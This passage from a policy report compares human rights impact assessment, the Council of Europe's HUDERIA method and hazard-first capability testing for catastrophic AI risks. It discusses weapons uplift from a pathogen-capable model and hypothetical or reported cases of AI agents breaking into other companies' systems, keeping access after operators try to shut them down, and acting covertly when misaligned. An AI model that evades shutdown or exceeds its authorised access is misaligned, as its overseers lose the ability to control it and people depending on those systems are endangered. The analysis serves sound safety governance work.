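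The pathogen case is somewhere in between. Epidemics kill, and small trials suggest that some models give real help to people planning an attack, but nobody knows how likely an attack is to succeed. Existing law therefore applies more easily to weapons uplift than to the extinction scenario that Druzin and colleagues focus on. Their argument would be stronger if it began with weapons uplift.

The requirement that the risk be close in place and time is also hard to meet. An engineered epidemic could begin in any city on any date. A lawyer could argue that everyone faces the risk as soon as the model is on sale, but this would stretch the Court's test a long way. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station challenged the renewal of its licence, and the Court found that they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger to themselves. The case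 was about access to a court rather than the right to life, so it does not settle the matter, but a nuclear accident resembles a catastrophic AI hazard more closely than decades of burning waste do.

Most successful cases before the Court have concerned known, local dangers. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Private Life and Right to Life at Risk* describes *L.F. and Others v. Italy*, a May 2025 case in which 153 people complained about pollution from a single foundry near Salerno. The Court found a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life. Heri points out that even in the Land of Fires judgment, the Court was responding to pollution after decades of inaction. She calls the ruling an important extension of existing doctrine, not a revolution.

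In the Italian case, the Court could still give the government two years to introduce a comprehensive strategy, independent monitoring and public information. A judgment after a smaller epidemic could also make a government prepare for the next one. But the worst disasters might leave no court to give a judgment, so the duty is useful against them only if states carry it out beforehand.

### Who owes the duty

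The right to life binds states, not companies. Druzin and colleagues accept that international human rights law does not currently require private developers to take precautions against extinction. Developers become legally responsible only when a state passes a law that applies to them.

States also have considerable freedom over what such a law contains. In the Italian case, the Court gave the authorities wide latitude to choose practical measures, but examined whether their response was prompt and systematic. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of AI regulation open. One state might require a licence for every powerful model, while another might rely on inspections and reporting. Both might comply, even if one allowed a model that the other banned. A breach would be easier to establish if a state did nothing.

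Druzin and colleagues see an advantage in the existing human rights courts and monitoring bodies, which can hear complaints without waiting for a new AI treaty. This advantage is smaller for the largest developers. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, and the European Court has no jurisdiction over the United States. The United States has ratified the Covenant, so it would still owe the duty, and the Human Rights Committee could criticise its periodic reports. But it has not accepted the Committee's individual complaints procedure, so a person at risk could not bring a complaint against it there. Someone in Europe could still try to argue that her own government had failed to protect her from a model on sale in her country.

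### What an assessor could take from the law

Even if a court accepted the whole argument and held that states must regulate catastrophic AI hazards, that general duty would not specify what the assessor in the pathogen case should examine, how she should measure weapons uplift, or when a risk is too high to allow a release.

The law offers some guidance on assessment. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018), the Committee wants states to carry out environmental impact assessments as part of protecting life. The European Court of Human Rights was more specific in the Italian case. It required the authorities first to find out which areas were polluted, with what and how badly, and then to manage the risks. They also had to investigate the effects on residents' health, act against the dumping and give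 people timely information about the danger.

The first task the Court set the authorities thus concerned the pollution, and they had to complete it before they could properly determine what the pollution was doing to people. This is close to a hazard-first assessment, and the Court derived it from the right to life. For AI, the corresponding first task would be to find out what a model can help someone do, or what an agent will do when its operators lose control of it.

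California legislators wrote a similar requirement into SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. As Druzin and colleagues explain, developers would have had to assess before release whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling "critical harm". That included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from certain conduct by a model acting with limited human oversight. The requirement would have been one way for a state to protect life, even though a developer could have met it without identifying an affected group, a decision about its members or an infringed right.

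Human rights law can reach a catastrophic hazard that an ordinary rights impact assessment misses. The case is fairly strong for foreseeable weapons uplift and for cyberattacks on essential services, and weaker for extinction scenarios whose plausibility experts dispute. Where the law applies, a state has to make sure that someone tests the models, because having developers complete a better assessment form is not enough to meet its duty.

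## The case for adding societal categories: the Council of Europe's HUDERIA

The right to life belongs to individuals, even when pollution affects a region of 2.9 million people. Some lawyers argue that AI can also damage interests that no individual holds alone, and that anyone who looks only for injured people will miss it. If these lawyers are right, an assessor might describe a catastrophe as harm to society without first identifying its victims. The Council of Europe has built an assessment method partly on this idea.

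### Three kinds of harm

In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm from AI. Individual harm damages one person's interests, such as those of a claimant whom the welfare agency wrongly refuses. Collective harm damages the interests of a group, such as the foreign residents whom the agency's system wrongly refuses more often than citizens. Societal harm damages an interest that society as a whole holds, such as democracy or the rule of law. Smuha argues that societal harm cannot be reduced to the other two.

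The welfare case shows why. Suppose the agency cannot explain its refusals, and the judges who hear the appeals get into the habit of trusting the system. Then even people who never claim a benefit live in a country where officials do not have to account for their decisions. That problem would remain even if the agency paid all 2,000 people it wrongly refused what they were owed.

The law often handles such harm badly. A person who goes to court must usually show a personal loss, and one citizen's share in a weaker democracy may be too small to prove. Environmental law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, since nobody owns the air, so Smuha borrows from it. She proposes mandatory impact assessments on which the public can comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information, participation and access to a court without having to prove individual harm.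 Rights assessment itself grew out of environmental assessment, so in a sense her proposals would partly return it to its origins.

An epidemic harms many individuals, so we can see that it is bad without a theory of societal harm. Such a theory could still help an assessor who cannot say who the victims would be. It fits loss of control more closely, because people who depend on an AI system they can no longer correct have lost some of their power to govern themselves, even before the system injures anyone.

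### From a proposal to a method

HUDERIA began in 2019, when the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, set up a temporary committee on AI. The committee's policy group asked the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, to turn an outline into something that project teams could use. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) was the result. It is very long, with just over a hundred questions in its opening questionnaire alone.

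On 28 November 2024, a successor committee adopted a much shorter text, the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). It describes the steps of an assessment but refers the reader to lists of risk factors and areas of concern that the committee had not yet written. The committee adopted those lists, called the Model, in November 2025. The Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, approved the methodology in February 2025 and the Model in February 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), published in April, contains both.

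HUDERIA has no legal force. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a binding treaty on the same subjects, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. States that join the treaty must have measures for managing the risks and impacts of AI, but they may use HUDERIA, adapt parts of it or choose something else. The Council says that HUDERIA is neither an aid to interpreting the treaty nor a means of implementing it, and that the lists in the Model are neither best practice nor minimum standards. A developer who skips an inconvenient question therefore breaks no rule. Leslie and colleagues had wanted their framework to help people comply with a binding law.

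There is little evidence yet of how HUDERIA works in practice. The Council of Europe's web page summarising the method, *HUDERIA*, contained no trial results in June 2026. The method is also unfinished. The April edition leaves two parts for another committee to write during 2026, the guidance on roles and responsibilities and the materials for consulting affected people. For now, the method's text is the best guide to how HUDERIA would treat a catastrophic hazard.

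### The four elements

HUDERIA begins with a context-based risk analysis, or COBRA. The assessor first describes the system's purpose, parts and setting. She also identifies the people it may affect and those who may affect it. The second group matters in the pathogen case because she can include a dangerous user there.

Next she looks for risk factors, which are features of the system or its surroundings that go with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. An example is an operator with too little training to notice when the system fails. The Council sorts these factors by the system's setting of use, its design and development, and its deployment. The assessor then lists the possible impacts and makes a first estimate of their severity and probability. This part ends with a triage, in which she decides how much of the remaining work the system needs.

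The second element is stakeholder engagement, which is optional. The assessor works out who has a stake in the system, sets a goal for consulting them and chooses a method, such as interviews. She should pay particular attention to people who face a disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable or have little influence over the system. HUDERIA also includes a "positionality reflection", in which team members consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. This exercise is mostly meant to address social advantage and disadvantage, but it also covers education and training. A team of software engineers could notice that none of them knows any epidemiology and bring in somebody who does. In the pathogen case, that might achieve more than interviewing members of the public.

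In the third element, the risk and impact assessment itself, the assessor studies how each impact could come about, then uses the findings to reassess its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Under scope, the Council of Europe suggests "big picture" questions, including whether the system, in combination with similar systems, could contribute to wider harm, for instance to public health.

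That question addresses a weakness in the usual measure of weapons uplift, which compares a person who has the model with a person who has only other tools. Suppose five companies sell models that give the same help with a pathogen. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing, because the user could have gone to one of the other four. An assessor who considered the five models together would see that they have made an attack easier. HUDERIA handles this better than a test that counts rival models among the other tools.

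The last element is a mitigation plan. The assessor should first try to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier situation, and only then to compensate them. This order also makes sense for catastrophes, because restoration and compensation would mean little after a very deadly epidemic. The team also repeats the assessment over the system's life, and more often when things change quickly. Reasons to review it include security weaknesses, new forms of misuse, and events with harmful or unintended consequences, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

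### What democracy and the rule of law add

The Model lists 17 areas of concern. The first 15 mostly cover familiar rights, such as privacy, education and fair conditions at work, along with the environment and the situation of children. The last two are democracy and the rule of law.

These two areas can affect how an assessor ranks risks. For human rights, the Council of Europe says that a team may give weight to grave effects on a few people and to mild effects on many. For democracy and the rule of law, it may give weight to wide and long-lasting effects on "persons, institutions and society in general". HUDERIA can therefore count harm to institutions, unlike a method that counts only harm to people. Neither passage mentions grave effects on many people, the combination that makes a hazard catastrophic, perhaps because the Council of Europe thought it too obvious to state.

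It is less clear whether the two areas amount to a new unit. According to Leslie and colleagues, the outline that the Turing Institute received directed assessors to identify human rights and "rights proxies for democracy and the rule of law". A proxy is a right that stands in for something harder to observe. To judge whether a system harms democracy, for example, an assessor checks whether people can still vote and speak. The proposal's single statement about harm to the rule of law covered only individuals' rights to a remedy and a fair trial.

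The adopted description of democracy keeps much of this approach. It covers individuals' ability to vote, stand for office, take part in public affairs and form opinions freely, and it cites treaty articles that protect those rights. It also mentions political pluralism and independent media, but describes pluralism as secured in large part by the protection of human rights. The possible harms include deception, manipulation and intimidation at a local, national or global level, all of which require someone who experiences them.

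The Council's concept of the rule of law goes further, covering the separation of powers, judicial independence, oversight of the executive and the work of anti-corruption bodies. These protect individuals, but an individual does not normally have a right to a well-run anti-corruption agency as she does to a fair trial. The adopted text treats the rule of law more broadly than the Turing proposal does.

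We can test the difference by imagining a harm to society that leaves everyone's rights formally intact. Suppose members of a parliament let an AI system write most of their laws, then vote for those laws without reading them. Citizens can still vote, protest and run for office, so an assessor who considers only the rights listed under democracy might find nothing wrong. If the executive controls the system, she could record under the rule of law that parliament no longer checks the executive. HUDERIA's democracy category is therefore close to a collective name for a set of individual rights, while its rule of law category is closer to a new unit.

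Even there, the assessor has to estimate the harm by looking at persons. She goes through the impacts for each area of concern "and each affected group". Scope and reversibility still mostly concern the people affected, and HUDERIA does not explain how to judge whether a country could restore a court that has lost its independence. An assessor can record that an institution is at risk, but she has to invent her own way of measuring the damage.

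Still, this gives her more grounds for identifying a harm in a loss-of-control case than the right to life alone. The Council describes the rule of law as the principle that all persons, institutions and entities are accountable to the law. In the agent case, a system keeps its access to hospital computers after its operators have tried to shut it down. If a court ordered the company to stop the system, the company could not obey, and that is a harm to the rule of law even if every patient survives.

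The new areas help less in the pathogen case. An epidemic might lead a government to suspend rights and close courts. The Council's list of treaty provisions on the rule of law includes article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which limits what states may do in such emergencies. These effects would be serious, but they would follow from the deaths, and an assessor who recorded only the damage to courts and parliaments would leave out the deaths, which are the main harm.

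An assessor who started from her industry might not reach the societal areas. The Model also matches sectors with areas of concern, and it connects democracy only with democratic processes, such as elections, public debate and the media. It lists 16 kinds of essential private service, from communications to farming, and connects none of them with democracy or the rule of law. For energy management by private companies, the only match is equality and non-discrimination. In the agent case, the agent enters the computers of electricity suppliers, where the more obvious concerns are power cuts and the deaths they could cause. The Council of Europe says the list is not exhaustive, so she may add those concerns.

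Other impact assessment frameworks also allow for harm that does not fall on an identifiable person. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published an ethical impact assessment in 2023 to support its recommendation on the ethics of AI. It covers environmental sustainability as well as matters closer to individual rights, such as privacy and fairness. ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard from 2025, gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable uses affect individuals, groups and society. But a category for societal harm only gives an assessor a place to record the harm, and she still has to find out whether the system can cause it.

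### The pathogen case, question by question

The Model presents its risk factors as questions with short explanations. Suppose the developer in the pathogen case goes through them before releasing its model.

In question A.3.1, the developer considers whether the system, "fully deployed as designed", will directly or indirectly affect local, national or global populations. "Indirectly" could include the victims of an epidemic, but "as designed" suggests that the question excludes the weapon. The developer would answer "global" either way, because it has customers everywhere. It would give the same answer for a model with no knowledge of biology, so the answer does not distinguish a dangerous product from a harmless one.

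The question on time scale (A.3.3) has a similar weakness. It covers the longest period over which the system could have direct or indirect effects. A thoughtful assessor might note that an epidemic could harm survivors for decades. But the Council of Europe illustrates a long-term effect with a migration agency that uses AI to sort visa and citizenship applications. A developer with that example in mind would probably think about its ordinary customers.

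The question on repurposing (B.6.7) comes much closer to the hazard. It covers possible uses of the system that raise new ethical or legal concerns, and it mentions "dual-use" and "capability escalation". A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, as much of biology can. The Council does not define capability escalation, but the phrase could cover a model that proves more capable than its makers expected. The Council's example is again domestic: somebody uses a system that checks identities by face to pick out petty criminals at a concert. The Council wants the assessor to update the assessment when people repurpose a system. In the pathogen case, the developer might learn of the new purpose only from the news, so it would have to consider the possibility beforehand, which the question allows.

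HUDERIA has a separate question on malicious use (C.6.1), so the developer could hardly avoid the subject. The assessor considers how malfunctions, misuse or malicious application could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Using the system to make a pathogen, against the developer's rules, is clearly malicious application. The Council's examples are weaker oversight and accountability and, at scale, misinformation and disinformation. An assessor who considered only those examples would miss the epidemic, but the question is broad enough to cover it.

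The question on autonomy (C.5.1) has little bearing on the pathogen case, because the model only replies to a person, but it suits the agent case better. The Council warns of "illusory" human oversight, where people nominally supervise a system that does most of the work. That fairly describes operators who believe they can shut an agent down but have never checked. A related question (B.6.6) includes built-in limits that stop a system from going beyond its intended scope on its own, which is the closest the Model comes to addressing loss of control. However, that question applies to systems that take or substantially inform decisions that may affect human rights, and a company running a security test on a closed network may conclude that its agent is not such a system.

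The last question, on proximity to a decision (C.7.1), misleads the assessor in the pathogen case. According to the Council of Europe, the risk to human rights may be higher when a system makes or strongly influences a decision, and lower when it gives only peripheral support. This is sensible for the welfare agency, but the pathogen model makes no decision about the people who die. An assessor who relied on this question would rate a model that helps with weapons as less risky than one that ranks job applicants.

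Overall, HUDERIA does better than the form in Article 27 of the EU AI Act. A developer could complete the Article 27 form honestly without mentioning a weapon, but would have to mention one to answer HUDERIA's questions on repurposing and malicious use with some care. The improvement comes entirely from these questions, not from the areas on democracy and the rule of law.

It is less clear whether the developer would then measure the hazard. Another question (B.6.3) covers evaluation and mentions review by independent experts, but its purpose is to catch errors, flaws and biases. A model that gives correct advice on growing a pathogen has made no error in that sense, and it is more dangerous the better it works. In HUDERIA, the Council also tells the assessor to consider the "marginal risk" of introducing AI into a situation. Taken seriously, this is the same comparison used to measure weapons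 uplift, but the Council raises it when the assessor is deciding whether AI is the right tool for its intended problem. To measure uplift, she would have to apply the comparison to a problem that only an attacker wants to solve.

### An open list and an early exit

The 17 areas of concern do not mention weapons or loss of control. The first area, on physical and mental integrity, cites the right to life, and its examples of AI risks are opaque decisions, faulty design, and systems that dehumanise or manipulate people. Under health, the Council mentions unequal access to care, breaches of medical privacy and mistaken diagnoses. Under the environment, it mentions AI's energy use and possible disruption of ecosystems.

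HUDERIA's lists are illustrative and open-ended, and the Council expects them to change with the technology, so a missing example is not an exclusion. An assessor can already write "engineered epidemic" under the right to life. But the Model exists to help people think of harms they would otherwise overlook, and an open-ended list cannot do this for a hazard that is not on it.

The Council could simply add an 18th area for weapons and loss of control, but this would mix two kinds of entry. The existing areas name things that people value and could lose, such as privacy or an independent court. Weapons uplift is a way of causing a loss, and the first area already covers the loss of life that could result. It would fit better among the risk factors, as a question about whether the system can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon and how the developer has tested this. The developer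 would need a capability test to answer properly. Nothing in HUDERIA's structure prevents the Council from adding this question.

The triage is a bigger problem. It has a reasonable purpose, since a full assessment of every spelling checker would waste time. The assessor may skip the rest of HUDERIA if the system will probably have no effect on people's rights or on public institutions. The Council of Europe adds that she could reach a similar conclusion if the impacts she has found are "insignificant or unlikely". On a literal reading, either condition is enough. A developer may well judge an epidemic that could kill millions to be unlikely, and the developer could then end the process without consultation, closer assessment or a mitigation plan.

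HUDERIA doesn't require this result. The same passage says that serious potential impacts may justify a range of responses, and the method as a whole considers both severity and probability. An assessor trained in human rights would know that severity normally comes first and would continue the assessment. But the Council lets the authorities or, where applicable, the project team decide how to combine the two. A team that wants to release its product on time has a reason to read the sentence literally.

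The Council's account of probability makes an early exit from the assessment easier, because assessors are generally meant to judge how probable a risk is by how much information they have that it is likely to materialise. That works for a welfare system with thousands of past decisions. But a developer that has never tested a new model for weapons uplift has no information that an attack is likely, and could call the risk improbable for that reason. In the Land of Fires case, the European Court of Human Rights refused to let Italy benefit from its own failure to investigate. On the Court's approach, missing tests would be a reason to continue the assessment, and HUDERIA would be safer if its triage instructions included this rule.

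### What the Council kept from the Turing proposal

Some of these weaknesses are new. The Turing proposal dealt with grave and uncertain harms more directly, although it had faults of its own.

| Subject | Turing proposal | Adopted HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of harm | Four grades, from "moderate or minor" to "catastrophic" | No grades |
| What the assessor grades | The worst case | The expected consequence |
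| Grave harm that looks unlikely | Experts and stakeholders confirm that the probability is low | The assessor may stop at triage |
| Intolerable risks | "Prohibitive" factors trigger precautionary measures | The team judges whether the use is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Reach and time scale | Fixed answers, up to the global population and future generations | Open questions with examples |
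| Proof that safeguards work | An assurance case | A mitigation plan and regular review |

Leslie and colleagues' top grade, catastrophic harm, includes the loss of the right to life, irreversible injury, the loss of welfare for entire communities, catastrophic harm to democratic society or the rule of law, and harm to the biosphere. Including harm to the biosphere is unusual in a rights assessment because it needs no human victim. A single wrongful death also belongs in the top grade, so the proposal relies on a separate score for the number of people affected to distinguish the death of one patient from an epidemic. The adopted text has no catastrophic grade. It covers the environment, but mainly as the protection of individuals from environmental harm.

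The change from the worst case to the expected consequence may matter more than dropping the word "catastrophic". In the proposal, the assessor grades a harm by its "worst-case scenario". Leslie and colleagues justify this by the precautionary principle, since a team at the start of a project knows little about what could go wrong. The Council of Europe defines the scale of a harm in almost the same words but leaves out the worst case, and it no longer refers to the precautionary principle. When somebody asks a model how to grow a microbe, the usual result is a better homework answer. An assessor who thinks about what she expects will write that down, and she is more likely to consider an epidemic if she has to imagine the worst case.

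The proposal also partly addresses the problem with the triage. If an assessor marks a harm as unlikely but the overall score still comes out as moderate or high, she must confirm the low probability with experts and stakeholders. Leslie and colleagues recommend further diligence even for systems with a low score. But for projects that could affect more than 100,000 people for ten years or longer, they recommend an oversight board and a full human rights impact assessment only if the assessor has rated at least one relevant harm as "possible" or more likely. A developer that rated every such harm "unlikely" would not reach that threshold.

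The Council kept the questions about reach, numbers and time, and much of the proposal's wording on deception and manipulation in politics. It also widened the question on repurposing. The proposal covered only uses that would fall under a list of prohibited systems, whereas the adopted version covers any use that raises further ethical, legal or regulatory concerns. This change makes the question more applicable to the pathogen case, because a general-purpose model can help someone develop a weapon without becoming a prohibited kind of AI system.

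The Council gained flexibility by cutting the rest. Public authorities and companies in many legal systems can use a short text more easily than a questionnaire with numerical scores, and scores can give a false impression of precision. These are good reasons to drop the scoring, but weaker reasons to drop the worst case or the check on low probabilities, which would have taken a few sentences.

The assurance case is the greatest loss for catastrophic hazards. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has a property such as safety. The team sets a goal, decides which properties the system needs to meet it, acts to secure them and collects the evidence. In the pathogen case, the developer might claim that its model gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon and support this with trials like the one in which Anthropic compared chemists with and without its model. In the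 agent case, it might claim that the agent stays inside the test network and support this with decoy targets like OpenAI's. The developer could make either argument without knowing who the victims would be. Leslie and colleagues used "safety" to mean accuracy, security, reliability and robustness, so a developer would have had to read the word more broadly. Even so, the assurance case gave developers a place in a rights assessment to report capability test results. HUDERIA now ends with a mitigation plan that starts from the impacts the assessor has already identified, so a team that has found no catastrophic hazard would have nothing about one to include.

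## Two arguments for keeping the assessments separate

HUDERIA has no obvious place for capability test results, which AI companies already publish in documents organised by hazard. Some risk analysts want to keep them there, because they think a list of rights distracts a team from finding out whether a disaster is possible. Some human rights advocates also want to keep catastrophe out of rights assessment, because they think it distracts from people AI is already harming.

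### What a hazard-first assessment counts

The units of a hazard-first assessment are a capability threshold, an actor, a route to harm and a safeguard, and none of these is a victim. The threshold is the level of ability at which the developer has to act. The actor is whoever would cause the harm, and the assessor describes that person's training and resources without needing a name. The route is the series of steps from the model to the disaster, and a safeguard blocks one of those steps.

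Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, follow this pattern. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies similar units to loss of control, where the actor is a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

| Unit | CB-1 | CB-2 | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Significant help with a known weapon | Replacing the few world-leading specialists | Causing harm without detection |
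| Actor | People with basic technical training | A well-funded team that lacks those specialists | The model itself |
| Route | Obtaining and using the weapon | Developing a new weapon from start to finish | Abusing the access that people give it |
| Safeguard | Filters on biology questions | Stronger controls on access | Monitoring and restricted computing environments |

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce experts. Anthropic therefore released the model to the public with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

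In its case on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It then considers what would happen if some of these claims were wrong, treating reversible and irreversible threats separately. This is close to the assurance case that the Council of Europe left out of HUDERIA. A critic can attack a single claim, and the developer then has to find better evidence for it. Anthropic still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but it acknowledges in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests have increased its uncertainty.

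The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) also starts partly from hazards, since it specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

Risk analysts have good reasons to assess a model's capabilities instead. A capability test can tell a dangerous model from a safer one, as OpenAI's decoy targets did. These tests also need unusual expertise, and a virologist who can judge whether a laboratory plan would work is unlikely to know much about discrimination in welfare decisions. If a company combined both assessments in one report, readers could overlook a bad result on weapons among good results on privacy, education and working conditions.

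### A trial with no victims

The uplift trials that developers run usually stop at written plans. Language models already beat experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but those tests do not measure manual skill or whether a beginner knows what to ask. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory on synthetic biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. They randomly assigned participants to use language models or only the internet. The researchers registered their design in advance, had independent judges decide who succeeded, and fixed their statistical plan before they learned which group was which.

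In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group with only the internet. Those are four and five people out of about 77 in each group, so the trial does not show a difference in either direction. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that participants with a language model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a moderate hindrance as well as a large benefit.

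Even a small benefit per task could matter if an attacker must succeed at several. Suppose a route has three independent steps, each unlikely to succeed without help, and the model multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4. It then multiplies the chance of completing all three by 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7. Using the two ends of the interval instead gives 0.4 and 18. The trial found no sign of a large benefit for the whole sequence, but too few people finished it to rule one out.

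These figures are ratios, whereas the usual formula for uplift subtracts one probability from another. A model that multiplies an attacker's chances by 2.7 is much more worrying if he starts with one chance in ten than with one in a million. The trial does not give the starting chance for a real weapon, or the number of people who would try. It also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about Mythos 5 or Opus 5.5.

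Still, Hong and colleagues could measure something relevant to the pathogen case without identifying anyone who might die, because they only had to specify the kind of person who would use the model and what that person would try to do. They could also get a reassuring answer, which an assessor cannot get by listing possible victims. But because the trial left out the victims, it did not measure harm. The participants would have succeeded just as often whether the skills they practised could lead to ten deaths or ten million.

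### Who sets the threshold

A rights advocate can reply that a hazard-first assessment is only as good as its threshold, which is usually written by the company selling the model. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, describes in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* how Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold. The earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the newer wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

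Anthropic calls this a clarification. It may be one, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model can help a team of experts a great deal without replacing the best specialists. Anthropic's June judgement, that Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers but fell short of CB-2, is easier to defend under the new wording. Anthropic did disclose the change, and its August risk report lists an updated threshold for new weapons among its policy changes.

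Outsiders can check some of the evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines what Anthropic has published and points out that the company relies heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. These are expensive for anyone else to repeat. To MCNAIR's knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026, before the release of Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), external evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, tested that model before its release. This partly answers the advocates. Outside testers can catch a company that measures badly, but the company still decides what counts as too dangerous. People would not accept the welfare agency writing its own definition of a wrongful refusal.

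### The case against existential-risk categories

The digital rights organisation Access Now made the advocates' case in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024), which objects to the growing influence of groups concerned with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss. Many of these groups are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Access Now argues that even the moderate ones take a "radically utilitarian approach" that conflicts with human rights, and that they draw public attention from real harms to speculative ones.

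Legislators have limited time, and the people AI is harming now can explain what has happened to them. Access Now's examples of current harms include surveillance, online violence against women and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Access Now also complains that the EU AI Act exempts law enforcement and migration authorities from transparency requirements. A parliament could remove that exemption without settling any dispute about the future of AI.

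The charge of utilitarianism concerns how people weigh lives. A utilitarian judges an action by the total good and harm it does to everyone, whereas human rights law limits what anyone may do to one person for the benefit of others. When the possible loss is all of humanity, almost any restriction can seem justified. *The future of human rights* (Dawes, 2024) describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on technologies that could devastate civilisation. One solution Bostrom analyses is a form of global governance able to keep the whole world under comprehensive surveillance. He examines the drawbacks as well as the benefits, but an assessor who counted only expected deaths would have no reason to count the loss of everyone's privacy.

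Access Now also thinks that companies that want to avoid strict rules benefit from the pressures on rights-based regulation, including existential-risk advocacy. This is plausible, because a company can fund research on a future disaster fairly cheaply, but it would lose customers if one of its current products were banned.

Not every rights organisation shares this hostility. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) published *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* in July 2023, when governments had only begun to respond to ChatGPT. IHRB took the warnings about uncontrolled AI seriously and discussed them alongside disinformation, discrimination and job losses. It complained that governments and companies were neglecting human rights standards in their response, and it wanted those standards to guide work on all of these risks.

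Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) supports the advocates in another way, by showing how much a rights analysis can establish without a forecast. Amnesty studied how companies collect and process training data for generative AI. It concludes that systems based on unlawful web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, are incompatible with the right to privacy, and it wants states to prohibit these systems. It also links the companies' dependence on huge datasets to discriminatory outputs, wrongful censorship, manipulation and the environmental costs of data centres. The report doesn't attack existential-risk research either, and its summary of findings doesn't mention the subject.

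In one of Amnesty's examples, from December 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal data from its training by telling it to repeat the word "poem". Nobody could list all the people whose data a company has scraped, since they include a large share of everyone who has ever posted online. Amnesty can still analyse the harm, because the company itself has already collected the data. The harm in the pathogen case is much harder for a rights analyst to establish, and the comparison suggests that this is mainly because it lies in the future and depends on a stranger's crime, rather than because the affected group is large.

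### The risk analysts' reply

A risk analyst can accept most of this argument and still reject its conclusion. One can object to an engineered epidemic without adding up lives, because each person it killed had a right to life. An epidemic would also be among the worst impacts a company could have under Amnesty's own test of severity, which is the usual one in human rights practice.

Access Now was also too confident when it dismissed "science fiction risks that will never materialize". By 2026 Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. These findings are no longer science fiction, though they do not show that AI will cause human extinction. The hazard categories have not always suited the companies either, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release because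 of them.

The evidence on attention is mixed. EU lawmakers put a fundamental rights impact assessment and systemic risk duties in the same law, so concern about one did not stop them from acting on the other. But they later postponed the rights assessment, while the AI Office has begun questioning developers about safety. An advocate could reasonably see this as a sign of regulators' priorities, although it doesn't prove that fear of catastrophe caused the delay.

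Amnesty's proposed ban would also leave part of the hazard in place. A ban on models built from unlawfully scraped data might well stop the model in the pathogen case, since most large general-purpose models depend on web scraping. Amnesty is more favourable to small language models, which are often specialised and can be trained on data from a single industry. But a small model trained on lawfully licensed virology papers could violate no one's privacy and still help someone make a pathogen, and only a capability test would reveal that it could.

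Human rights groups and risk analysts differ mostly in the kind of evidence they require before they act, rather than in the number of deaths they are concerned with. Access Now and Amnesty both condemn the use of AI to select military targets in Gaza, where the harm is mass killing. They treat it as a human rights matter because it has happened and they can say who is responsible.

### One guide for both

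Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to bring the two approaches together in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022, revised February 2023), which gives recommendations for the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They regard protecting human rights as a critical part of reducing catastrophic risk, partly because catastrophes often hurt disadvantaged people most.

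In the part on catastrophe, Barrett and colleagues tell assessors not to concentrate only on the most likely scenarios, and to keep a scenario on the list even when they cannot yet measure its probability or size, especially if the impact could be severe. HUDERIA's triage lacks this instruction. Barrett and colleagues also list factors that could lead to catastrophic consequences for society, including simultaneous failures in several essential services, badly specified goals, harms that accumulate across a population, and a model with many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one. The last factor would be enough to flag the model in the pathogen case before anyone had tested it.

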